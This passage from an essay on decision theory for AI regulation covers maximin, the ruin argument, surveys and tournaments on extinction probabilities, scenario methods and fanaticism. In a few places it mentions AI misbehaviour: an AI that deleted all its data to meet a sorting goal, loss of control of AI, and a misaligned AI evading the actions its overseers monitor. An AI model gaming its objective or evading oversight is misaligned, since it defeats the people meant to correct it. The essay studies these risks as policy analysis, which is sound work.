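In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls the rule "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, because it is likely to reduce well-being, but lists four conditions that make it attractive. In two of them, the worst case is either fairly likely or so bad that ordinary cost-benefit analysis might recommend eliminating it anyway. Another is a fat tail, which Sunstein describes as a distribution where very bad outcomes are more probable than merely bad ones. (The power laws discussed earlier don't fit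 this description, because larger losses are always rarer under them.) The last is Knightian uncertainty. Sunstein emphasized this condition more in the book *Averting Catastrophe* (2021), arguing that officials may need maximin when they lack important information and the worst outcome is too disastrous to contemplate.

By 2024 Sunstein had proposed something closer to a procedure. Officials should ask how much worse the worst case is under one option than under the other, and how much people would lose by avoiding it. They can often answer both questions roughly without any probabilities. Suppose a new technology will bring somewhere between a $2 billion gain and a $10 million loss each year. Under maximin, the government would ban it, but Sunstein might allow it because the potential loss is small and the potential gain is large. If the worst case were a million deaths, the answers would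 favor a ban.

When both the danger and the potential gains are enormous, the two questions give no clear answer. Sunstein says that decision theory can't supply the necessary judgement, and calls the end of the paper a "(mildly desperate) request for help". He still concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability when waiting to learn more would be imprudent, even if governments take too many precautions as a result.

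### The argument from ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, defend precaution by a different route. A gambler who loses everything can't win it back, because the game is over. If each round carries an independent probability p of ruin, the chance of ruin within n rounds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

For a risk of 0.1% a year, this gives:

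| Years | Chance of ruin |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

If the same risk of ruin is taken repeatedly, the chance of eventual ruin approaches certainty, however small the risk is each time. Someone who accepts a small risk of ruin as a reasonable one-off has the same reason to accept each later one. Taleb and colleagues conclude that we should treat total ruin as inevitable wherever there is a genuine risk of it.

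Repetition has the opposite effect on ordinary gambles. Buchak compares a coin flip that pays $10 or nothing with a guaranteed $4. Cautious people might take the $4 if they could choose only once, but over a long series nearly everyone should prefer the coin, which will almost certainly average close to $5 a flip. Officials usually go by the average for the same reason, but that reasoning fails for extinction, because one loss ends the series.

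The ruin argument also has limits. If the danger comes from a single event, such as the first time anyone builds an AI far more capable than people, a 0.1% risk stays at 0.1%. The risk may instead recur but shrink with time. If it starts at 0.1% a year and falls by 1% of its value every year, the cumulative chance of ruin never exceeds about 9.5%.

The risks might not be independent either. Suppose there is a 10% chance that frontier AI is dangerous, in which case every new model has a 1% chance of causing ruin, and a 90% chance that no model ever will. The first release then carries a 0.1% risk. After 100 releases the chance of ruin is 6.3% instead of 9.5%, and it can never go above 10%, because each release that people survive is some evidence that frontier AI is not dangerous. But each generation of models is more capable than the last, so the risk per release could rise, and then the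 formula with a constant p would understate the chance of ruin.

Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin does infinite harm because it lasts forever, so no finite benefit can outweigh even a tiny chance of it. This is harder to accept, partly because of their own argument about repetition. Suppose other dangers give humanity a 0.01% chance of extinction each year, so it can expect to last another 10,000 years. A one-off 0.1% risk of extinction from AI then shortens that expected future by 10 years. The same risk repeated every year would cut it to about 900 years. Both losses are finite, and the second is far worse, as their argument about repetition implies. If both were infinite, we couldn't compare them this way. The expected loss is infinite only if the other dangers eventually fade almost to nothing.

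Taleb and colleagues limit the precautionary principle to harm that can spread through a whole system and never be undone. They think nuclear accidents are too local to qualify, but that genetically modified crops qualify and should face severe limits. Frontier AI looks more like the crops by that test, since companies can run copies of one model all over the world. Sunstein says the examples of modified crops and nuclear power "look badly out of date", and takes this as a reason to be cautious about applying such arguments to particular technologies.

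Taleb and colleagues would answer that a good record proves little about the risk of ruin. The arithmetic supports them, since 30 years without a disaster is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a yearly risk of almost 10%. But no technology introduced in the past 30 years has a record long enough to rule out such a risk, so the case for strict limits has to rest on evidence about how the harm would happen and spread.

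### Tokson's argument for regulating AI

The law professor Matthew Tokson applies maximin directly to frontier AI in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024). He is responding to the computer scientists behind *AI Snake Oil*, who argue that policymakers shouldn't act on extinction risks that nobody can quantify. Tokson asks the reader to imagine that scientists warn an agency about a new technology. They can't measure the risk precisely, but most researchers in the field expect the technology to be remarkably dangerous. Few people would want the agency to wait for exact figures before acting. Governments already regulate under this kind of uncertainty in areas such as pandemics and climate change.

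Tokson concludes that meaningful regulation of AI is better than leaving the industry alone or waiting to see what happens. Tokson saw California's SB 1047, which would have imposed basic safety requirements on frontier developers, as a small step in the right direction. The governor vetoed it two weeks later.

Tokson cites a survey as evidence of danger, saying that most AI experts in it put the probability of extinction or something equally bad at 10% or more. This overstates the 2023 survey of AI researchers, in which the median estimate was 5% on the general question and reached 10% only on a question about losing control of AI.

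The figure is also an odd basis for maximin. If officials can rely on a probability of 5% or 10%, they don't need maximin, because expected value already justifies very large precautions. But if the figure is unreliable, they can't use it to show that the risk is substantial. The best answer is probably that experts' estimates can establish a threat as realistic, in Gardiner's sense, without being accurate enough to use in an expected-value calculation. This would explain why Tokson requires only a "nontrivial" risk of catastrophe before maximin applies.

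### Does AI meet Rawls's conditions?

AI satisfies the first condition at least partly, because researchers' estimates differ so widely, although some people deny that Knightian uncertainty exists at all. Whether it satisfies the third condition depends on which disaster a rule is meant to prevent. Human extinction is an outcome one can hardly accept, but the FRONTIER bill's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage is far less severe. Americans tolerate tens of thousands of road deaths every year for the sake of driving. A maximin argument for preventing AI-assisted fraud, or even a serious industrial accident, would therefore fail the third condition.

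The second condition is the hardest to meet. It might hold for extra income if someone is already comfortable in a rich country, since extra income adds little well-being in Jones's model when relative risk aversion is 2. But in the same model, longer lives justify a much higher risk of extinction than extra income does, which implies that people care a great deal about living longer. People who are now poor or seriously ill don't have the satisfactory minimum that Rawls's argument assumes.

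Rawls recognised that maximin goes wrong when the possible gains are large enough. He considers a choice between an option that pays 0 or n and another that pays 1/n or 1. Maximin always favours the second, because 1/n is more than 0. When n is a million dollars, that means giving up a chance at a million dollars to be sure of a ten-thousandth of a cent. Rawls accepts that this is irrational for large n, but replies that such extreme choices don't arise in designing a society's basic institutions. Regulators of AI can't give that reply, because the possible gains might be that large.

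But how much society gives up depends on the policy, and most proposed rules fall far short of a ban. The $3 billion testing rule costs about $9 per American, which nobody would miss if it bought real protection. A month's delay to life-saving medicine would matter much more. A permanent ban on frontier AI would mean giving up everything the technology might offer, so it fails the second condition unless people care little about those benefits. The condition would hold best if developers could get most of the medical benefits from narrow systems with no realistic way of causing extinction. Rawls's argument would then be strong, because society would lose relatively little by giving up general-purpose AI.

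### "Of course they should"

Because the conditions are so mild, critics can object that the argument is trivial. If people can eliminate an uncertain danger of catastrophe for $1, they obviously should, and nobody needs a principle to see that. Sunstein adds that real disputes are almost never like this, because precautions cost money and create other problems. Gardiner's principle therefore seems to apply only where everybody already agrees.

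Defenders can point out that people don't agree about cheap precautions. An analyst who used expected value couldn't recommend the testing rule without showing that the chance of disaster was above 0.06%, and *AI Snake Oil* argues that no one can show that. Someone who accepted Gardiner's principle could approve a $3 billion measure without settling that probability, provided the measure removed a realistic threat of extinction and sacrificed nothing else of importance.

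The costs of maximin can still add up when a society applies it repeatedly, even if applying it once seems harmless. Sunstein imagines a society that faces 10, 20 or even 1,000 hazards that each have an unknown probability of catastrophe, along with many ordinary hazards, some of them 90% likely. If the society follows maximin and pays to remove the potentially catastrophic hazards, it may run out of money after the first and have nothing left for the ordinary ones, even the likely ones.

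### Harsanyi's objection

The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1975, in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, that maximin leads to absurd decisions. Harsanyi imagined a New Yorker with two job offers, a tedious and badly paid one nearby and a wonderful one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means flying there, and the plane might crash. Since death is the worst possible outcome, maximin requires the New Yorker to take the bad job, however safe the flight. (A consistent follower of the rule would also have to worry about being run over on the way to work.)

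Economists usually put the objection in terms of risk aversion. Someone who follows maximin when the probabilities are known behaves as if infinitely averse to risk, and no real person is that averse. With θ at 10, the society in the earlier example would give up 83 of its 100 units to remove a 1% chance of falling to 10. As θ grows without limit, that figure approaches 90, the whole difference between the good and bad outcomes, and the probability of the bad outcome stops mattering.

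Rawls later agreed that maximin would be irrational as a general rule. The job offers don't meet the conditions for using it, because airlines' safety records give the probability of a crash and the New Yorker cares a great deal about the better job. Sunstein adds that maximin implies infinite risk aversion only when the outcomes have probabilities. Without probabilities, choosing the option with the best worst case doesn't show how someone would treat a gamble with known odds.

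That reply works for pure Knightian uncertainty but is weaker when officials know a range. Sunstein concedes that if the chance of disaster is between 0.02% and 0.05%, an unqualified maximin rule could require officials to eliminate the risk even though every figure in the range is small. A version of Harsanyi's objection then applies. Regulators who believe the chance of an AI catastrophe is between 1% and 10% are also working with a range, although they would hardly need maximin to justify acting at those odds.

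Harsanyi proposed that people choosing principles for a society should assume they have an equal chance of being anyone in it, and pick the principles that give the highest average well-being. Moehler (2018) argues in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* that Rawls and Harsanyi disagree about morality, and that neither made a technical mistake. Harsanyi uses equal chances to express an ideal of impersonality, in which everyone's well-being goes into one total. Rawls leaves probabilities out to model people's autonomy and what they owe each other. People disagree about AI in a similar way. Some think a government may accept a small chance of killing everyone if the average outcome is good enough, and others think it has no right to make that trade on people's behalf.

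In experiments by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, which Sunstein cites, people choosing a principle for dividing up income usually preferred the highest average with a guaranteed floor over either maximin or the highest average alone. For catastrophic risk, the nearest equivalent to that floor is a cap on CVaR.

### When a precaution only lowers the odds

Maximin can also reject a precaution that a cautious person would want. Like CVaR at the most extreme levels, it counts the cost of the testing rule but not the halved chance of disaster, because the disaster can still happen. It would reject the rule even if testing cut the risk by 99%. It would also have rejected SB 1047, which would have made disasters less likely without ruling them out. Tokson's sensible standard, that regulation is justified if it reduces a meaningful catastrophic risk, is therefore different from maximin.

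Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic helps a little. If a precaution makes a disaster so unlikely that it no longer counts as realistic, officials can drop it from the list of outcomes, and the worst case improves. But a precaution would get credit only for crossing that threshold, even if it barely reduced the risk. Cutting the risk from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000 would count for nothing if both are realistic.

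Another approach, the statistician Leonard Savage's minimax regret rule, compares regrets instead of outcomes. Regret is the difference between what an option yields in a given situation and what the best option would have yielded. If models are safe, or if they are dangerous and the tests miss it, a government that chose testing regrets wasting $3 billion. If models are dangerous and the tests would have caught it, a government that skipped testing regrets losing nearly $10 trillion. The largest possible regret is far smaller with testing, so testing passes without anyone having to estimate a probability. But almost any cheap measure passes if it would have prevented a catastrophe in some situation, so officials would still have to judge which situations are realistic.

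Buchak uses probabilities but changes how much weight they get. Ordinary expected utility gives a benefit that arrives with probability p a weight of p, while Buchak's theory gives it a weight of r(p), where r describes the person's attitude to risk. A cautious person might use r(p) = p². Buchak's example is a choice between law school, with a 99% chance of a career worth 1, and music school, with a 10% chance of a career worth 10. Failure is worth 0 in either field. Expected utility slightly favours music, by 1 to 0.99, but the cautious person favours law, by 0.98 to 0.1.

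For the testing rule, with losses measured in dollars, r(p) = p² roughly doubles the weight of the disaster. The weighted loss is $20 billion without testing and $13 billion with it, including the cost of the tests. The break-even probability falls from 0.06% to 0.03%. A steeper function such as p²⁰ would multiply the weight of a rare disaster by about 20, as 95% CVaR does. Unlike CVaR, it would leave some weight on good outcomes, so lost benefits would still count.

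Buchak thinks that a wide range of risk attitudes is reasonable, and that when we choose for people whose attitudes we don't know, we should presume they are as cautious as a reasonable person can be. Climate policy affects future people, who can't tell us how much risk they would accept, so it should put heavy weight on the worse outcomes. The same presumption would apply to AI safety rules, which also affect future people. In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), Buchak argues that this aversion to risk is a better basis for the precautionary principle than an aversion to unknown probabilities. A regulator who accepts that argument can be cautious and still consider how much a precaution lowers the odds of a bad outcome, but must first estimate those odds.

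## Whether AI catastrophe can be given a probability, and what follows if it cannot

Expected welfare, CVaR and Buchak's rule all require a probability of catastrophe. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), the computer scientists behind *AI Snake Oil* whom Tokson was answering, argue that nobody has a probability for AI that could justify a public policy. They object to a government restricting people because of a number that nobody can explain, but not to researchers forecasting extinction or companies using the forecasts.

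### No reference class, no theory, no record

Most estimates of risk come from counting past events. A car insurer counts accidents among similar drivers, a group that forecasters call a reference class. Choosing the class takes some judgement, but a different choice might change the insurer's estimate by only 20% or so. To estimate the risk of human extinction from AI, people have tried using extinct animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps with the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

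A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has watched an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. The danger from AI depends on how the technology progresses and how people govern it, and nobody has a comparable theory of either.

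That leaves personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why a forecaster's good record is little reason to trust their judgement about rare events. One forecaster always gives the true probability. Another does the same but never goes below 1%, and so hugely overstates one-in-a-million risks. If they forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that the first is better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

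Those totals are so large mainly because the forecasters answer different questions, so luck outweighs the small difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 questions would be enough under either rule, and about 1,000 if every event had a true probability below 1%. So it is possible to test forecasters on kinds of rare event that have many instances, such as failures of a particular machine part. The obstacle for AI extinction is the lack of a reference class, because there aren't 1,000 events that resemble it.

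Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Scoring rules could also raise the estimates. A forecaster who thinks 1% and one in a million equally plausible can expect the best score by answering about 0.5%, the average of the two. But an official who maximises expected welfare would also want that average, so this effect isn't a bias in cost-benefit analysis.

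They also argue on political grounds that a liberal state owes people a justification for limiting their freedom, and that reasonable people can reject a guess as justification. They conclude that governments should not restrict AI development and should choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight Institute in 2025, suggests early warning systems, mandatory reporting of harmful incidents and whistleblower protections.

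They have since emphasized the downsides of restrictions more. In May 2026, in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they argued that a measure needs a stronger justification if it acts on anticipated harm, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They were fairly relaxed about voluntary testing before release, which could give defenders time to prepare, and much more worried about licensing. Most recently, in November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) called advanced AI transformative in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* and said that resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, must become central to managing its risks.

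This is a strong case against treating a figure such as 5% as a measurement, but a weaker one against restrictions, because it also implies that nobody can show the risk is low. Narayanan and Kapoor said in 2024 that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is also a probability judgement without a reference class. Tokson objects that their political principle, taken seriously, would invalidate a large share of existing law. People who would die in a catastrophe could also reasonably reject a policy that exposes them to it.

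### What surveys and tournaments found

The largest survey is the one that the research group AI Impacts ran in late 2023. It contacted people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, and 2,778 of them replied, about 15% of those it approached. Different respondents saw different versions of the question about extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment:

| Possible cause | Time limit | Median answer |
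|---|---|---|
| Future advances in AI | None | 5% |
| Future advances in AI | 100 years | 5% |
| Human inability to control future AI | None | 10% |

These answers are inconsistent, because extinction through loss of control of AI is only one way in which advances in AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Researchers who had worked out a probability would not have given the narrower question the higher figure. The 15% response rate is also a problem, since people who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer.

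Tournaments give people more time and a reason to think. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one in 2022 with 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and the rest experts on AI and other dangers. They spent months forecasting, exchanging arguments and trying to persuade each other. Narayanan and Kapoor give these figures for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100:

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
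|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

Few participants changed their minds, although the organisers paid people for persuading others. The written explanations contained hardly any quantitative models of how powerful AI might lead to disaster. Nobody could score an extinction forecast in time to pay a prize, so the organisers rewarded people for predicting what others would forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this works only if more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth. When there is little evidence, the method may just reward forecasters for staying near a number everyone already knows.

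The institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. After weeks of discussion, neither side had moved much towards the other. Much of the disagreement came from broader views about the world, such as how quickly societies change and how well they adapt.

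Pooling the answers doesn't remove the problem. Three invented estimates of 0.01%, 1% and 10% have an ordinary average of 3.7%, a median of 1% and a geometric mean of 0.46%. Someone who gives each forecaster an equal chance of being right should use the ordinary average to calculate expected welfare, but the 10% estimate accounts for nearly all of that average. No method of averaging will remove a bias that the forecasters share.

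### Being right about AI progress

Forecasts about AI progress can be checked against events. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts also predicted when AI would reach certain milestones. Both groups underestimated the pace of progress, superforecasters more than experts. The median superforecaster expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. Superforecasters gave a gold by 2025 a 2.3% chance, and experts gave it 8.6%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of that year's six problems, enough for gold.

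This weakens one reason for trusting the superforecasters' low estimates of extinction, but it doesn't show that the experts' higher ones are right. The chance of extinction from powerful AI is the chance that someone builds it multiplied by the chance that it then kills everyone. Results such as the Olympiad gold are evidence about the first of these chances. Suppose a superforecaster who put the risk of extinction at 0.38% had thought powerful AI 50% likely by 2100 and now considers it certain. If nothing else changes, the estimate doubles to 0.76%, still about a quarter of the experts' median.

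Speed could change the second number too, because fast progress leaves less time to find and fix dangerous faults. Experts questioned by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2026 put the chance of a catastrophe before 2100 five times higher if AI progressed fast than if it progressed slowly. By their estimates, recent progress is a reason to worry more. But nobody has been able to check that multiple, and a good record of forecasting what AI can do doesn't test it.

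### Estimating the parts

AI catastrophe has no reference class, so Tokson breaks it into steps that do have precedents. The first step is AI outperforming people generally, and its existing lead at chess, Go and many standardised tests is some guide to whether that will happen. The second is such an AI working against human interests, as some existing systems already have. One AI trained to sort data quickly found that the quickest way was to delete all of it. For the last step, Tokson points to species that died out after people or invasive animals arrived. The extinction rate has risen to between 100 and 1,000 times its historical level since humans came to dominate ecosystems. A forecaster then multiplies the probabilities of the steps.

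Each probability has to assume that the earlier steps have happened, and errors multiply along with the estimates. Suppose, with invented figures, that a forecaster gives these ranges:

- 50% to 90% that someone builds AI more capable than people
- 10% to 50% that such an AI is misaligned
- 1% to 50% that a misaligned AI of that kind causes extinction

The product ranges from 0.05% to 22.5%, a 450-fold difference. The last step contributes most of the uncertainty, and its precedents are the least convincing, since no extinct species designed its rival or could study it beforehand. Tokson is right that forecasters have some basis for their numbers. They can also use the method to find where they disagree, but it doesn't make the total precise.

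### Does every decision imply a probability?

The economist Milton Friedman rejected Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. He held that we can treat people as if they gave every conceivable event a probability, because their choices reveal one. Phillips-Robins applies this to someone who says no probability can be put on a terrorist attack in the New York subway tomorrow, but takes the subway to work anyway. That person must think the chance is very small.

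The Dutch book argument leads to a stronger conclusion, that refusing to assign probabilities is irrational. It treats a probability as a fair price for a bet. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 and another pays $1 if it doesn't. Someone who would pay 10 cents for the first and 95 cents for the second can be sold both for $1.05. Exactly one ticket will pay, so the buyer loses 5 cents whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. On this argument, the only way to be safe from one is to have prices that obey the laws of probability, which here means that they add up to $1.

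The argument assumes that people will take one side or the other of a bet at any price. Suppose instead that someone would buy the first ticket for 3 cents or less and sell it for 10 cents or more, would buy the second for 90 cents or less and sell it for 97 cents or more, and would refuse to trade either ticket at prices in between. No combination of these trades guarantees a loss. So a person who declines some bets can hold a range of 3% to 10% instead of a single probability and still be safe from a Dutch book.

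Phillips-Robins accepts that people can decline a bet but argues that policymakers can't avoid a decision, since doing nothing is also a policy. On this argument, choosing badly exposes them to a Dutch book and leaves society worse off. But a Dutch book guarantees a loss however events turn out, while a policy that goes wrong is usually a gamble that failed. A single decision also reveals very little about the probability officials assign to disaster. If officials who maximise expected value reject the testing rule, one can infer that they put the chance of disaster below the break-even figure, but not whether they think it is 0.05% or zero. If they reject the rule because they think the state has no right to impose it, one can't even infer that they put the chance below break-even.

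Friedman's claim is also untrue of many people. In a well-known example from Daniel Ellsberg, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn, whether the winning color is red or black. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn fits both choices. Preferring the first urn when red wins implies that red is less than 50% likely in the second, and preferring it when black wins implies the same of black, but the two chances have to add up to 100%.

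Defenders of Knight's distinction add that a probability someone gives when pressed isn't always worth acting on. The philosopher Jon Elster gives the example of a political scientist pressed for the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000. Phillips-Robins answers that the remedy for bad estimates is better estimates, and that intuitions such as the precautionary principle are subject to the same psychological biases. That is good advice where evidence can improve the estimate, but the tournaments suggest that months of effort do very little to improve estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI.

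Friedman's argument still holds as a demand for consistency. Suppose one agency refuses a $1 billion measure that would reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe by a certain amount, while another spends $10 billion for the same reduction. Swapping the two decisions would save $9 billion and leave people equally safe, and officials can see this without knowing how likely the catastrophe is.

### Rules for a range of probabilities

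If officials have only a range of probabilities, treating every figure in it as equally likely is an arbitrary way to get a single number. For a range of 0.01% to 10%, that method gives an average of about 5%, while treating each tenfold step as equally likely gives about 1.4%. Decision theorists have proposed rules that work with the range itself.

In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed choosing the option whose lowest expected welfare across the range of probabilities is highest. This rule explains why people avoid betting on Ellsberg's second urn. If the share of red balls could be anything, a bet on either colour has a worst-case chance of zero. Unlike under plain maximin, a precaution can score better by making disaster less likely, even if it doesn't rule disaster out. The rule's weakness is that the result depends on only one end of the range. Officials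 who adopted the range of 0% to 70%, which covers the middle 90% of answers to the AI Impacts survey, would usually plan for 70%, even if nearly every researcher had given a much lower figure.

Smooth ambiguity aversion, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji introduced in 2005, uses the whole range of probabilities. The analyst calculates expected welfare under each one, then averages the results in a way that gives extra weight to the bad ones. The extreme estimates still affect the result but no longer determine it alone. However, the analyst has to judge how plausible each probability is, and people who can't choose between 0.1% and 10% may not be able to do that either. The analyst also has to justify the size of the extra weight.

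Minimax regret, in its version for ranges, picks the option whose largest possible shortfall in expected welfare, compared with the best available option, is smallest. It avoids the one-sided pessimism of Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, because needless caution causes regret too. But adding an option that nobody chooses can reverse the decision. In this invented example, the middle columns give expected welfare at each end of the range:

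| Option | Low risk | High risk | Largest regret without C | Largest regret with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 | 12 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| C | 0 | 12 | – | 10 |

The rule picks A when A and B are the only options, but it picks B when C is added, even though neither A nor B has changed. A lobbyist could exploit this by persuading officials to add a drastic proposal to the analysis that nobody intends to adopt.

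All of these rules apply only once officials have a range of probabilities. They don't help officials choose that range or consider a disaster nobody has thought of.

### Scenarios first, estimates afterwards

Carpenter and colleagues designed a method called "dark speculation" for disasters that nobody has thought of. One group writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how often such an event would happen and how much damage it would do. An agency combines these estimates with those for disasters that have already happened, publishes the result and commissions another story, for as long as a new scenario seems worth its cost.

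Carpenter and colleagues take the US terrorism insurance programme as their template. In one exercise, the Treasury asked insurers to imagine a car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta that spread radioactive caesium about 10 kilometres downwind. The insurers had to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers. Carpenter and colleagues sketch an AI version in which a terrorist uses an AI model to design a nerve agent and contaminates New York subway cars with it, exposing 5,000 passengers.

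Each scenario adds to the total its yearly frequency times its average loss. If the underwriters think an attack would happen once in 1,000 years and cost $50 billion, it adds $50 million a year. Without the exercise, an analyst with only a 20% chance of thinking of the attack would leave out $40 million of that on average. The exercise separates the scenario writers from the underwriters because a frightening story can make its author overestimate the danger, while underwriters who didn't write it are freer to decide it is very unlikely.

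The proposal is more useful for imagining catastrophes than for estimating their probability. In the Atlanta exercise, the insurers mainly estimated losses, which they could do because they knew which buildings and workers they covered. Carpenter and colleagues also want underwriters to supply frequencies, which Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody can justify. Underwriters are good at estimating frequencies when they have past claims to learn from, but an imagined catastrophe produces none. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates can't be checked against reality. They allow for errors in the estimated losses but assume that these average out to zero. If the underwriters all set the frequency ten times too high, or all set it ten times too low, further rounds wouldn't reveal the error.

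The underwriters need to price classes of similar attacks, because a bomb at one particular corner on one particular morning has almost no chance of happening. Somebody has to decide how wide each class is and make sure no two overlap, or the total will count some disasters twice. The mathematics also requires the average loss to be finite. Unless losses are capped, that excludes any power law with an exponent of 1 or less, including the one that forecasters' answers implied, which had an exponent of about 0.2.

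Some disasters will remain unimagined however many scenarios people write, and a long list could make officials overconfident that they have covered everything. Terrorists might learn from published scenarios. A misaligned AI might avoid the actions its overseers had described and were watching for, so Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some scenarios secret. Secrecy would make those scenarios harder to share and check.

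The stories may be more useful than the estimates. The subway scenario has several points at which someone could stop the attack, such as when the terrorist asks the model for a suitable chemical or looks for a laboratory. A regulator designing the testing rule could require developers to check whether their models would answer the terrorist's request. The regulator can choose that test without a probability, but still needs one to decide how much to spend on it.

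## Whether tiny chances of huge losses should decide: the fanaticism objection

Even officials who have a probability for every outcome can be uneasy about where expected welfare leads. Suppose a research programme would lower the chance of human extinction by one in a billion, and extinction would prevent a trillion future lives. The programme then counts as saving

1/1,000,000,000 × 1,000,000,000,000 = 1,000 lives

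Expected value favours funding the research even if the same money could save 900 hospital patients for certain. The patients would then die, and the research would almost certainly make no difference.

A trillion is also a small figure in this literature. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who gave a 1% chance to a future with 10^52 digital lives. Bostrom concluded that cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point was worth 10^20 lives, though his inputs give 10^30. With numbers this large, no ordinary public programme could have a comparable expected value.

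### Posner's particle accelerator

In the 2004 book *Catastrophe*, Richard Posner analysed a real policy case, the collider that Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island started up in 2000 to smash heavy nuclei together. A few people worried that a collision might create a "strangelet", a speck of exotic matter that would convert everything it touched into more of the same until the Earth was a ball about 100 metres across. Most experts thought this extremely unlikely.

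Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, sets out Posner's sums. Benefits of $250 million a year for ten years exceed the collider's cost by about $400 million in present value. Posner prices extinction at $600 trillion and puts its chance at 1 in 10 million a year, which makes the risk cost $500 million. The collider therefore fails by $100 million. Two teams of physicists had published upper bounds on the chance, and the result depends on which one an analyst uses:

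| Yearly chance of disaster | Cost of the risk over ten years |
|---|---|
| 1 in 500,000 (Brookhaven team, main bound) | $10 billion |
| 1 in 10 million (Posner) | $500 million |
| 1 in 500 million (CERN team) | $10 million |
| 1 in 500 billion (Brookhaven team, lowest case) | $10,000 |

The $600 trillion figure is just as uncertain. Posner counted 6 billion deaths, doubled them to allow for future people, and valued each life at only $50,000, arguing that people care less about very small risks. Parson finds none of the reasons for that discount persuasive. A conventional value would raise the total at least fortyfold, and then even the CERN team's bound would be enough to eliminate the collider's net benefit.

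The probability itself is also unclear. In *The End of the World As We Know It?*, an article for Harvard's student newspaper, Hemel gives Posner's 1 in 10 million as the chance over the whole decade, or 60 expected deaths a year. On that reading, the risk costs about $50 million and the collider passes the cost-benefit test. The Harvard physicists Hemel consulted put the risk at effectively zero, because high-energy cosmic rays have hit the moon for billions of years without destroying it. Posner had already argued in his book that those collisions scatter nuclei, while head-on collisions in a machine might let them clump.

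Posner doesn't seem to have wanted the calculations alone to decide the question. Resources for the Future's *Environmental Catastrophe and Cost-Benefit Analysis* reports Posner as saying that a one-in-many-million chance of destroying the world was not a strong enough argument for stopping federal funding. That reaction is sensible, but someone who maximises expected value needs to justify it.

### Pascal's mugging

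In 2009, Bostrom described a purer version of the problem, called Pascal's mugging. The name refers to Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of eternal life outweighs anything a person could gain on Earth. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to return tomorrow with a reward. You think the chance that the stranger will do so is one in a quadrillion, so you refuse. The stranger then offers a quadrillion days of happy life, then a thousand times that. Unless your estimate of the chance falls as fast as the offer rises, some offer will give handing over the wallet a higher expected value than keeping it.

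In policy, the mugger could be anyone who wants to stop a project. Phillips-Robins notes that if extinction is bad enough, the mere suggestion that a project might cause it would be enough to block the project, even without evidence.

### A chain of good trades

The obvious response is to refuse such gambles. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show why that is harder than it looks. Someone on their deathbed holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years and works with probability 0.999. This seems an excellent trade, and so does the next one, for 100 years at a probability 0.1% lower again. The devil keeps going:

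| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10^100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | 0.0045% |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | Less than 1 in 10^21 |

After 50,000 trades the ticket is worthless in practice and its holder dies that night, even though each trade multiplied the prize by ten and reduced the remaining chance of winning it by only one part in a thousand.

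The same chain of comparisons can be made with losses, which a regulator is more likely to face. A 99.9% chance of ten years of suffering seems worse than one year for certain, and a slightly lower chance of 100 years seems worse still. By the end of the chain, a chance of less than 1 in 10^21 of an unimaginably long period of suffering counts as worse than one year of suffering for certain.

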